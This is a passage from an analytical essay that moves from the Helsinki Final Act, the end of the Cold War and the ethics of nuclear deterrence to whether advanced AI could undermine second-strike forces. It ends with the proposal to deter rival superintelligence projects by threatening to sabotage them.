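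The police arrested Orlov in 1977, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp. His group dissolved itself in 1982, when nearly all its members were in prison, in internal exile or abroad. Charter 77 had gathered fewer than 2,000 signatures by 1989. The political scientist Daniel Thomas nonetheless argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the Final Act helped to bring down communism. Activists reported abuses to Western governments, which raised them at a series of review conferences, so open repression put the trade and respectability that leaders wanted at greater risk.

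The Helsinki Final Act seems to have had less influence in Poland. The trade union Solidarity attracted nearly ten million members within months of its foundation in 1980, and they joined because of food prices, wages, the Catholic Church and hatred of foreign rule at least as much as because of the Helsinki agreement. The Final Act probably had most influence on the small number of people who later led the new governments, such as Havel, who went from prison to the presidency of Czechoslovakia in the course of 1989.

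Helsinki also shows one way that a balance can advance an argument between rivals. Because Soviet leaders could not conquer the West, they wanted it to recognise what they held, and in exchange they agreed to wording that their own citizens could quote. Rivals who were sure of winning would have had no reason to make that concession.

### How one creed gave way

In December 1981 Soviet leaders decided not to invade Poland to suppress the Solidarity trade union. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told the Politburo that they could not risk an invasion even if Solidarity took control of Poland. The Polish army imposed martial law instead. By 1989 the Polish government was deep in debt and negotiating with the union it had banned, and it agreed to contested elections for some seats in parliament. In the June elections Solidarity won every seat open to it in the lower house and 99 of the 100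 seats in the new senate. Hungary opened its border with Austria to fleeing East Germans in September, and the Berlin Wall fell in November. Except in Romania, where about 1,100 people died, the old governments fell with little bloodshed.

In the Soviet Union, Gorbachev had relaxed censorship and allowed partly competitive elections, and the republics used their new parliaments to demand independence. Soviet troops killed 14 civilians in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, in January 1991, but Gorbachev drew back from wider repression. Hardliners tried to remove him that August and failed within three days. In December more than 90 per cent of Ukrainian voters chose independence, and the Soviet Union dissolved within the month.

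One reading of these events is that a contest of ideas ended peacefully. Khrushchev had told Americans that people could judge for themselves which system was better, and they did. About three million East Germans moved west before the Berlin Wall went up, and many of those who stayed watched West German television. By the 1980s Soviet officials had travelled, read the statistics and stopped believing what they said in speeches. Soviet citizens and much of the Communist Party had changed their minds without being conquered.

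The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth offered a harsher reading in 2000. They argued that the truce ended because the Soviet Union, the weaker power, could no longer afford the competition and gave in. Growth had nearly stopped, the price of oil collapsed in 1986, allies cost more than they returned, and isolation from Western companies was leaving Soviet technology further behind. In their view, Gorbachev's new ideas were mostly a dignified way to retreat.

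The Soviet economy made some change necessary, but the beliefs of Gorbachev and his colleagues largely decided what that change was. Weakness alone does not explain the retreat, because other communist governments survived worse. North Korea's leaders kept power through a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. On the same June day that Poles voted, the Chinese army cleared protesters from the centre of Beijing, killing at least several hundred of them, and the Chinese party still rules. Retaliatory weapons probably made the Soviet retreat easier, because with more than 30,000 warheads, Soviet leaders could give up Eastern Europe and concede the ideological argument without fearing an invasion.

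That is encouraging for anyone who wants rivals to settle their differences without war, but the way the argument proceeded is less encouraging. For most of the period, Soviet censors kept the case for liberal democracy from the people best placed to judge it, and the Soviet system lasted about five years after they stopped. The two sides agreed on principles only when the Soviet Union had largely abandoned its own. In the Charter of Paris of November 1990, it and its former adversaries committed themselves to democracy as "the only system of government" of their nations.

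### Truce, consensus or a society of states

A modus vivendi is a truce that the parties keep because of the balance of forces or of interests, without shared principles. The American philosopher John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that such a truce is unstable. He had in mind a single democratic country whose citizens hold different religions and philosophies, but his model was a treaty between two hostile states, and his historical example was Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when each side thought rulers had a duty to suppress heresy. His argument has four premises:

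1. Each party keeps the terms only because, as things stand, keeping them serves its aims better than breaking them.
2. Each party still has aims that would harm the other, and would pursue them if it could do so cheaply.
3. The balance between them will shift sooner or later.
4. Once it has shifted far enough, one party will do better by breaking the terms.

The truce therefore lasts only as long as the balance. Rawls preferred an overlapping consensus, in which each party accepts common political principles for reasons drawn from its own creed. A Catholic might support religious freedom because faith has to be voluntary, while an atheist might support it because no government is competent to judge religious matters. Neither would withdraw that support if their group became the majority.

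The Cold War fits some of this well. The United States left the ABM Treaty once it was much stronger than Russia. NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999, and the Baltic states in 2004. These countries had asked to join, with good reason given their history, but many Russians saw their admission as the stronger side rewriting the terms.

The third and fourth premises are less secure when both sides have nuclear weapons. In the sixteenth century, a few more regiments could make a truce worth breaking. A state with a secure second strike can fall far behind in wealth, allies and tanks and still be too dangerous to conquer, so the balance has to shift very far before breaking the peace is worthwhile. Russia in the 1990s was poor and disorganised, and nobody invaded it. Rawls's argument survives in a narrower form, because the peace then depends entirely on the retaliatory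 force staying secure.

The second premise does not hold forever either. Rawls thought that people who begin by tolerating each other out of weakness can come to value toleration, as Europe's Christians eventually did. Gorbachev's generation had grown up under coexistence and no longer wanted world revolution enough to make sacrifices for it. But such a change may take generations, and the truce has to hold until then.

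The British philosopher John Gray rejected Rawls's ideal. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000) he distinguished the hope that toleration will lead everyone to agree on the best way of life from the more modest aim of letting different ways of life coexist peacefully. He defended the modest aim, which he called modus vivendi, because he believed that some goods conflict and no common measure ranks them. The life of a warrior and the life of a monk can both be good, but nobody can live both fully. If that is so, a final consensus would mean the defeat of many good ways of living rather than the attainment of wisdom.

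Gray offers the best case for thinking that the survival of rival systems has value in itself, but his argument supports the Cold War precedent less than it may appear to. He held that some evils are bad in any way of life, and that in modern conditions a government is legitimate only if it upholds the rule of law and its citizens can remove it without violence. The Soviet Union, most of the governments it installed, and several that the United States installed failed that test. Both blocs also claimed to know how all people should live, which is the belief Gray wanted people to give up. A truce between two such creeds is a modus vivendi in Rawls's sense, but it has much less of what Gray valued.

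Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, took a position between the two. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977) he argued that states with no government above them can still form a society if they recognise some common interests, consider themselves bound by common rules, and work through shared institutions. The institutions he listed were the balance of power, international law, diplomacy, war and the management of affairs by the great powers. The rules can be minimal. States need to limit violence, keep most of their promises and respect each other's possessions, which they can do while despising each other's religion or economics.

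Bull describes the Cold War better than the others do. The superpowers kept embassies in each other's capitals throughout, negotiated treaties, installed a hotline, and tacitly accepted each other's spheres in Europe. These habits amounted to more than a balance of forces but far less than common principles. But the members of Bull's international society are states. Great powers help to keep order partly by controlling their neighbours, so from this point of view the crushing of Hungary was a harm that came with keeping order, and perhaps even a means of keeping it. Bull knew that order and justice can conflict, and did not claim that order should always prevail. In a long reflection, however, individuals do the reflecting, and Bull's rules do not protect them from their own governments.

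### Whole populations as hostages

Even the people who benefited most from the balance lived under a threat of death. McNamara's standard called for threatening to kill tens of millions of Soviet citizens, many of them children, and Soviet forces threatened Americans in the same way.

The theologian Paul Ramsey imagined a holiday weekend when everyone drove carefully, and nobody died on the roads, because someone had tied a baby to the front of every car. This would still be a monstrous way to regulate traffic. The moral question about nuclear deterrence is whether it differs from tying babies to cars in any way that matters.

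In May 1983 the Catholic bishops of the United States voted by 238 to 9 for a pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*, that gave deterrence what they called a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". Their starting point was the just-war rule that nobody may intentionally kill innocent people. It followed that a government may never attack cities as such, even in retaliation for an attack on its own. They could also see no situation that would justify using nuclear weapons first. They followed Pope John Paul II, who had said the year before that deterrence could still be acceptable as a step towards disarmament, and attached three conditions:

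1. The weapons may serve only to prevent others from using theirs, so plans to fight and win a long nuclear war are unacceptable.
2. A country may have enough weapons to deter, but may not seek superiority.
3. Governments must treat deterrence as a stage on the way to disarmament.

The Reagan administration assured the bishops that it did not target Soviet civilians as such, but this did not comfort them much. American planners had identified 60 military targets in Moscow alone, and an attack on those would kill most of the city's people, whatever the planners intended.

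Three Catholic philosophers, John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez, thought the compromise incoherent. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987) they argued that the threat works only if a government is prepared to kill innocent people should deterrence fail. If killing them is wrong, so is being willing to kill them, and so is a policy that depends on that willingness. They concluded that the West should give up its deterrent even if Soviet domination followed. Few governments would listen to this, but the bishops have no easy answer. They could say that the weapons deter simply by existing, without anyone intending to use them on cities, but this has the same problem as a secret bluff, because the officers must still be ready to launch.

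The bishops' conditions have also fared badly. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, which suggests some progress towards disarmament, but no treaty now limits the two largest arsenals. In 2017 Pope Francis condemned the possession of nuclear weapons as well as the threat to use them.

Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, reached a similar practical conclusion by another route. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he argued that a political community may break the rule against killing civilians in a supreme emergency, when it faces a danger that is both imminent and of an extraordinary kind. He thought Britain was in that position when it began to bomb German cities, because Nazism was close to victory and Britain had no other means of striking back, but no longer was by the time it destroyed Dresden. Nuclear weapons, he wrote, had made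 supreme emergency a permanent condition, because a government facing a nuclear rival can protect its people from destruction or blackmail only by threatening something it could never justify doing. He thought this a bad way of coping, acceptable only while no better one was available, and believed governments had a duty to look for one. He also replied to Ramsey that the babies on the cars are prisoners, while the people whom deterrence threatens can go about their lives and mostly do not notice.

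Walzer's exception to the rule against killing civilians was originally narrow because it was brief. An emergency that lasts for decades becomes normal, and a rule that governments may set aside for as long as they have powerful enemies forbids little. People in 1940 could at least see how their emergency might end. A balance meant to protect centuries of deliberation would keep the exception in force throughout.

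The comfort of not noticing the threat also depends on nothing going wrong, and on how many people are at risk. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia would kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Most of the dead would be in countries that had neither made nuclear threats nor been protected by them.

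A defender of deterrence can accept all this and still argue that it saves lives. Suppose that without nuclear weapons the great powers would fight a war like the Second World War, with 60 million deaths, once every fifty years on average, or 1.2 million deaths a year. If a nuclear war would kill five billion people, deterrence saves lives on average only if the chance of such a war stays below about 1 in 4,200 a year. The period without nuclear war since 1945 is much too short to show that it does. People who think freedom from foreign rule is worth some additional deaths will accept a higher risk. But Brazilians and Nigerians, who would also starve after a nuclear war, are entitled to ask why Americans and Russians should decide how much risk is acceptable.

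## Would nuclear retaliation survive advanced AI?

The fifth premise of the argument from precedent is that Cold War conditions would recur among AI-empowered actors. The most important was the secure second strike. A state that could use AI to destroy its rivals' retaliatory forces could threaten them with destruction with little to fear in return.

### The claim that superintelligence could disarm a rival

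The best-known argument that advanced AI could defeat nuclear retaliation comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), one of his Situational Awareness essays, he wrote that superintelligence would probably let a state destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent before the rival could use it. He expected better sensors to find the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers, and millions or billions of mouse-sized drones to slip into the rival's territory and sabotage its weapons. Robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, and superhuman hacking might shut down the rival's armed forces. He wrote that a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, and that a lead of months might be enough.

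Aschenbrenner supports this with the 1991 Gulf War. A technological lead of 20 to 30 years let the American-led coalition destroy more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31. He expects billions of automated scientists to open a similar gap within a few years. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and a nuclear power that lost every battle could still destroy its opponent's cities.

Part of the worry is older than modern AI. In "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that computers were eroding the two main ways to protect a missile, putting it in a hardened silo and hiding it. They estimated that a warhead on an American land-based missile had about a 54 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and 74 per cent in 2017. For warheads on submarines, the chance rose from 9 to 80 per cent. By then, satellites and drones could also watch an area for longer,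 detect smaller objects and send back data faster.

AI could speed up this trend, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a 2026 80,000 Hours interview, makes this point. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment, doubt that AI could make any of four routes to a disarming attack reliable: tracking submarines, finding mobile launchers, intercepting missiles and attacking command networks.

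### Submarines

To find missile submarines, a navy using AI would combine data from thousands of sensors and use machine learning to search for faint patterns that human listeners miss. Underwater drones could patrol the open ocean. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) suggests that sensors might also line narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, the US military academy, adds less familiar signals, including tiny changes in water temperature and the swirling wake behind a moving hull.

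Submarines have to be detected through seawater, which blocks radar. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and it bends and scatters. Submarines are very quiet, and growing merchant ship traffic helps mask their sound. In February 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without detecting each other. Horowitz points out that a small underwater drone has little room for batteries, must itself stay quiet, and cannot easily send messages while submerged.

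An attacker also has to find every submarine at the same time. Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so a country whose navy found eleven of twelve would still face devastating retaliation.

A navy can use simple countermeasures, such as playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, jamming the sensors, or sending out drones that imitate its submarines. The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, reports a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, beyond the reach of enemy ships. But a lake is much smaller than an ocean, so this would help only if each country could keep foreign sensors out of its lake.

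The physical limits have not always kept submarines hidden, since the US Navy trailed Soviet ones without modern AI. Small nuclear powers are more vulnerable than the superpowers were. Britain usually has one missile submarine on patrol, so an attacker who sank it and struck the base could destroy the whole force.

### Mobile launchers

Russia, China and North Korea also carry missiles on large trucks that can leave their bases and hide. AI is well suited to recognising these trucks. China drives its launchers through Beijing in parades, so anyone can collect pictures of them and train a program to find the same shapes in satellite images.

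Suppose a satellite spots a launcher and then loses sight of it. If the launcher drives at v kilometres an hour for t hours, it must be within a circle of π(vt)² square kilometres. The table gives that area for a launcher moving at 40 km/h. The last column assumes that one warhead wrecks any launcher within 3 km and the attacker can cover the area without gaps or overlaps.

| Time since the last sighting | Area to search (square km) | Warheads needed to cover it |
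|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 35 | 2 |
| 15 minutes | 314 | 12 |
| 30 minutes | 1,257 | 45 |
| 1 hour | 5,027 | 178 |

If faster analysis cut the delay from an hour to 15 minutes, the area where a launcher could be would shrink by a factor of 16, because it grows with the square of the time. To hit a hundred launchers an hour after losing them, an attacker would need 17,800 warheads, more than exist in the world. After 15 minutes it would need 1,200, which a state with 1,550 deployed warheads could just about manage.

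AI can shorten the time it takes to recognise a mobile launcher, choose a weapon and send the order. It can do little to shorten the missile's flight, which lasts about half an hour for an intercontinental missile and perhaps 15 minutes for one fired from a nearby submarine, and the launcher can move in that time. Drones that followed each launcher until the warhead arrived would solve this problem, if the defenders did not shoot them down. Horowitz thinks that tracking launchers continuously and then striking them instantly across a large country would depend heavily on unproven technology.

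By the same formula, the defender gains a lot from simple measures. A launcher that drives at 60 km/h instead of 40 more than doubles the area it could be in. With three convincing decoys for every real launcher, the attacker needs 4,800 warheads instead of 1,200. Lalwani also mentions netting over roads, short moves at night or under cloud and, in a crisis, destroying the attacker's satellites, though she considers that provocative.

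Mobile launchers have to stay on or near roads that can bear their weight, so the area an attacker must search is often smaller than the full circle within their driving range. Launchers parked at their base are not hidden, so mobility protects the force only if it has some warning of an attack or keeps some launchers on the road at all times.

### Missile defence

A state that could not destroy all its rival's missiles on the ground might try to shoot down the rest. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reported intercepting 99 per cent of about 300 drones and missiles. Many were slow drones, and the few weapons that got through carried conventional explosives, whereas one nuclear warhead can destroy the centre of a city.

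Suppose that each interceptor independently has a 90 per cent chance of stopping a warhead. Firing one interceptor at each of 1,550 warheads would let about 155 through. Firing four at each, or 6,200 in all, would leave about a one-in-seven chance that at least one warhead got through. If each warhead flew with ten decoys that the defender could not tell from the real one, the same protection would take more than 68,000 interceptors.

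Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the economics of missile defence favour the side firing the missiles, because decoys cost less than interceptors. The robot factories Aschenbrenner describes might overcome that advantage, since a rival without them could not keep up even with cheap decoys. The assumption that interceptors fail independently is harder to defend. A software flaw common to all of them would make them miss together, and it could go unnoticed because nobody can rehearse against thousands of incoming warheads.

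Fearon adds that nuclear weapons do not have to arrive by missile. A state that feared a perfect missile shield could smuggle small devices into its enemy's cities or release them from underwater drones near ports. He asks why smuggling them should be harder than smuggling drugs, which criminals do in huge volumes. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean, partly because the United States left the ABM Treaty.

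Fearon also cites Ukraine's June 2025 attack, in which it smuggled drones deep into Russia and launched them at airfields there. But those drones damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, so the attack also resembles Aschenbrenner's scenario on a small scale. Bombs hidden abroad would be dangerous, because their owner could not guard them properly and their discovery might start a war.

The routes could also be combined. If a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of 1,550 warheads and missile defences then stopped 90 per cent of the rest, about eight would arrive. The prospect of losing eight cities would deter most leaders, but people who judge each route separately will overestimate how much retaliation would survive all of them.

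### Command networks

Progress in AI would help more directly with an attack on the network that carries launch orders, because that is largely a software problem. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider it the most plausible route. According to the Modern War Institute, the American nuclear command network comprises more than 250 separate systems on the ground, at sea, in the air and in space, and at least one of them probably has a weakness. Even a delay of some hours might give the attacker time to hunt down launchers and submarines. In the survival arithmetic, a small chance of cutting off every launcher at once matters more than losing many individual launchers.

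Fearon answers that a state can air-gap its most important systems, physically separating them from outside networks, and can protect radio orders with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that warheads are not connected to any network and that missiles can fly with 1950s technology.

But air gaps can fail. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection, probably after somebody carried it in on a memory stick. People are the weak point in Fearon's scheme too. He admits he is not sure what a state could do if AI could brainwash or blackmail officers and national leaders.

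The attacker would also face great uncertainty. It could not test its program on the rival's live network without risking discovery or an accidental war. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation, because the British letters to submarine captains and the Soviet Perimeter system exist in case no order arrives.

### Can anyone say what a superintelligence could not do?

Fearon doubts that AI could give a state high confidence in a disarming strike, and his reasons apply to every route. He builds on *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) by Edward Geist of RAND. Fearon complains that if people can credit AI with any ability, the only policy that makes sense is to destroy all AI research at once. He therefore looks for limits that would hold for any intelligence.

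Physics and chance both limit what an advanced AI could do. If a general chooses between routes of attack by flipping a coin in a private room, no AI can know the result in advance, because it lacks the detailed information it would need. The most important limit is complexity. A disarming strike needs thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people to work correctly at the same time, and it happens only once. Air traffic controllers can learn from millions of ordinary flights, but nobody has data on attempts to destroy a nuclear arsenal. An AI could run simulations, but its users would struggle to tell whether they were accurate.

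Geist makes a stronger claim about sensor fusion, the task of combining many readings into one picture of where everything is. As Fearon summarises him, results in theoretical computer science imply that no computer could do this well enough for a disarming strike. But such results usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and in practice a good approximation is often enough. Simplified versions of protein folding are also intractable in theory, yet AI now predicts the shapes of most proteins well. Geist's best reply is that a navy can add decoys to make the problem as hard as possible, whereas no one is trying to make protein shapes hard to predict.

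The opposing view is that nobody can set limits of this kind. Rendall and colleagues quote the political scientists Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that a superintelligence would have the powers people have traditionally ascribed to "gods and God". Rendall and colleagues suggest that humans speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They add that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

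The gorilla comparison is a good reason not to put the probability near zero, but it does not justify a high one, because it would support a claim about any feat, including some that physics rules out. Fearon's limits are also weaker than they first appear. A government cannot rehearse the whole strike, but it can test many of the parts. For example, a navy can send a boat in peacetime to check whether a submarine is where its AI located it.

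The part of Fearon's argument that holds up best concerns the attacker's leaders. Even if a superintelligence could disarm Russia, a president would have to believe that it could, and risk the country on reasoning that no human could check. Lalwani asks whether a president told that an AI had located every Chinese weapon would accept this without question. For now, a president surely would not. But if the AI had been right about everything else for ten years, the president might well trust it on this too.

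### What a 95 per cent strike would change

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that even a 95 per cent effective first strike would not change the basic situation. The surviving five per cent of Russia's arsenal could still do enormous damage to the United States, and they think most leaders would not attack without complete certainty.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument depends on what 95 per cent means. If 5 per cent of the weapons always survive, retaliation is certain. Russia would have about 78 of its 1,550 warheads left, and China 30 of its 600. The attacker would lose many cities even if half of those failed to arrive. If the strike instead has a 95 per cent chance of destroying everything and a 5 per cent chance of failing completely, the attacker would probably escape retaliation. In Tan's formula, with the loss from retaliation set at 100 and the loss from the attack itself at 1, a state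 would then attack for a gain of about 6. A leader who believed that a rival's creed threatened all of humanity might accept those odds. They are therefore right about the first case, but right about the second only if leaders are very averse to risk.

They also cite American restraint during the nuclear monopoly, which is weak evidence because the early arsenal could not have disarmed the Soviet Union.

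If retaliation survives, a huge lead in AI would give a country less power over nuclear rivals than many people expect. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which favours the stronger side, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting some risk of nuclear war.

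Nuclear deterrence would protect much less than the whole world, as it did in the Cold War. Goldstein and Salib expect that a country far ahead in AI could win proxy wars easily and might start more of them. They think the country that lost the AI race could no longer police the globe but could still defend its own territory. Nuclear powers could then keep their rival creeds, while the leader spread its own wherever nobody would risk nuclear war to stop it.

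### Whether rivals can adapt in time

Decoys, new codes and faster trucks protect a state only once they are in place. Winter-Levy therefore thinks the critical question is whether AI capabilities improve faster than threatened states can adapt. If they do, those states face a window of vulnerability.

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. That length was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported a doubling time of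 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Doubling every four months is an eightfold gain in a year.

AI has improved just as quickly at hacking, the skill needed to attack command networks. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated, as a precaution, as "High" risk in hacking. In September, according to its *Path to Astra*, it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the top of its scale.

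These figures come from work done on computers, but progress in finding submarines also depends on ships, sensors and time at sea. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI nevertheless makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. A century of ordinary progress would then be complete by 2040. The last of twelve new American missile submarines, the Columbia class, would not yet have made its first patrol, and the technology for finding it would already be about fifty years ahead of what was expected by the end of its service life. The tenfold figure is an assumption. The same speed-up could also help engineers hide submarines, but finished hulls are hard to rebuild.

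In a simple model, let F be the time an attacker needs to turn an idea into a working capability, N the time before the rival notices, and R the time the rival then needs to respond. The attacker's window of advantage lasts N + R − F, and no window opens if that is zero or negative. Suppose new sensors take three years to build, the rival notices after one year, and its countermeasures take four more. The window then lasts two years. If AI halved all three times, the window would shrink to one year, although new threats might also appear twice as often.

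The danger is greater if AI shortens F more than it shortens N and R. A program that analyses existing satellite images might need only three months to enter service. If N is still one year and R is still four, the window grows to four years and nine months. N might be even longer because, as Winter-Levy notes, rivals might not notice that the United States had begun using such a program. Cheap countermeasures help because they reduce R. A state can string netting over its roads in weeks, but building a new submarine takes most of a decade.

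Institutions also slow down the attacker. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. Fearon points out that a brilliant weapon design still needs factories, training and thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. According to Horowitz, one of the main obstacles to adopting AI in the American armed forces is the fear that nobody can fully test it. A window of vulnerability does little harm if it closes before the attacker trusts its new capability, but the defender's procurement may be just as slow.

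In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage contrasts the pace of AI with that of the Cold War. The superpowers reached a fairly stable balance only after strategists had spent a long time working out ideas such as mutual assured destruction, and diplomats and officers had learned to talk to each other. With AI, he writes, the strategic situation could change within weeks or months, as it often does among AI companies. Like Karl Mueller, he fears that such rapid change could lead a frightened state to strike first. His comparison with companies is only partly convincing, because a navy cannot deploy a new sensor network overnight the way a company can release a new model. He accepts that procurement will slow things down, but expects competition to make delay intolerable.

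Sarah Kreps, whose essay opens the same collection, reaches the opposite conclusion. She argues that the greatest danger is in the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states have to guess what their rivals can do. She blames similar uncertainty for the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Faster progress would shorten this period, if governments could follow it through published test results and the size of data centres. Once AGI existed, leaders could use it to forecast how a crisis might escalate, and even rivals might come to share some forecasts.

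Kreps's argument requires AI development to be both fast and visible, but these may conflict. She admits that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. A fast race also gives everyone less time to interpret what they see. Her argument also depends on whether nuclear retaliation would survive AGI. If it would, as Fearon expects, getting through the uncertain period quickly could be reassuring. If Aschenbrenner is right, the race ends with one state able to disarm the others, and speeding it up would give the other states more reason to attack first.

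Uncertainty can also restrain an attacker. The Modern War Institute expects AI to fill the contest between hiders and finders with fake signals and false images, which might make a leader less willing to gamble on a first strike. AI would probably make leaders less sure that their own attack would work, which encourages caution, but also less sure that their forces could survive a rival's attack, which encourages haste.

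### How doubt encourages risky automation

Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike forces, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. A government that trusts its submarines can wait while officers check a warning, but one that fears losing everything in the first few minutes has a reason to let machines decide, or to give more people the power to launch.

The limited evidence so far fits this. The United States, which has reliable submarines, promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in every decision about using nuclear weapons. Russia, which is weaker in conventional forces and worries about American missile defences, is building the uncrewed Poseidon. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Horowitz thinks Pakistan might be similarly tempted.

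Goldstein and Salib describe extreme steps that frightened governments might take. If assassination by drone became a real danger, a president could give launch authority to more people. A state could build a system that fired its missiles unless someone regularly sent a coded message to stop it. A weak state might threaten to blow up a hidden stockpile on its own territory, an explosion that could cool the world's climate even if no missiles were launched. Each of these measures would raise the risk of an accidental war.

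Automatic warning systems add another danger. A program that learns to recognise a nuclear attack has to train on simulated attacks, because there are no real ones. Its operators may also trust it too much, a habit called automation bias. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft after their identification systems mistook them for threats. An officer who relied on such a program in Petrov's position might have reported the five missiles as real.

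AI might also make nuclear forces safer. Horowitz notes that a reliable program could recognise a launch sooner and give leaders more time to think. Uncrewed submarines that can stay at sea for months, he adds, could make a small arsenal harder to destroy. He also thinks that armed forces have strong reasons to avoid weapons they cannot control. In his account, people tend to trust a new technology too much at first and too little after it disappoints them, then learn from experience roughly how far they can rely on it.

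This leads Horowitz to a different view of speed from Brundage's or Kreps's. If the technology develops slowly, armed forces will not think it ready to use, and if it develops quickly, it may become reliable before it does much harm. He sees the biggest risk in between, when governments are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still makes serious mistakes. His account mainly concerns programs built for particular tasks. It does not cover a rapid advance that gives one side a reliable means of disarming the other. In that case, speed is dangerous even if every system works as intended.

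A state can keep its ability to retaliate and still make nuclear war more likely. If automation and wider launch authority raised the yearly risk of nuclear war from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the chance of avoiding one for three centuries would fall from 74 to 55 per cent. The country whose AI frightened its rival into these measures would also face the higher risk. Winter-Levy and Lalwani advise governments to search their nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit, and to stop describing AI as a wonder weapon, because a rival may believe the claim and act on it.

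## Deterring AI projects by threat of sabotage

A state might try to stop a rival from building superintelligence for fear of being disarmed by it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a form of deterrence on this basis, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage any AI project that might let a rival dominate the others.

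### From espionage to missiles

Hendrycks and his co-authors think governments will threaten to sabotage rival AI projects whether or not anyone plans a regime around such threats. A country that built a superintelligence and kept control of it would have other countries at its mercy, and if it lost control, everyone might die, so the others have a reason to act early. Most of the debate assumes that the United States and China would threaten each other.

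The clearest trigger is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research and development for their successors without human researchers. A country that achieved this first might turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. Its rivals would then choose from a ladder of responses:

1. Espionage, to learn what the project is doing and where.
2. Covert sabotage, such as tampering with training so that the model turns out worse than expected.
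3. Open cyberattacks, for instance on a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Physical attacks on data centres, with missiles or drones.
5. Wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI.

Starting with mild measures gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that attacks on AI projects are feasible today. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that companies cannot easily put them underground. Most AI companies have poor security. Powerful states could also block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

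Several measures are meant to keep the threats from escalating. Governments would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable and what they would do at each stage. They would improve their cyberattacks so that they did not need missiles, and build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. They would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that nobody attacked a data centre that only ran chatbots. They would also not heavily fortify their AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this last measure to the ABM Treaty, under which each superpower left its population open to retaliation.

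### How far the nuclear comparison goes

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | Progress towards superintelligence |
| When it comes | After the harm | Before the harm |
| What it destroys | The attacker's society | The AI project, except on the top rung |
| How visible the red line is | Usually unmistakable | Known through spying, inspection and guesswork |
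| Hiding and hardening | Stabilising when they protect retaliatory weapons | Destabilising when they protect AI projects |
| How long it has to last | As long as the weapons exist | Some years, until something better replaces it |

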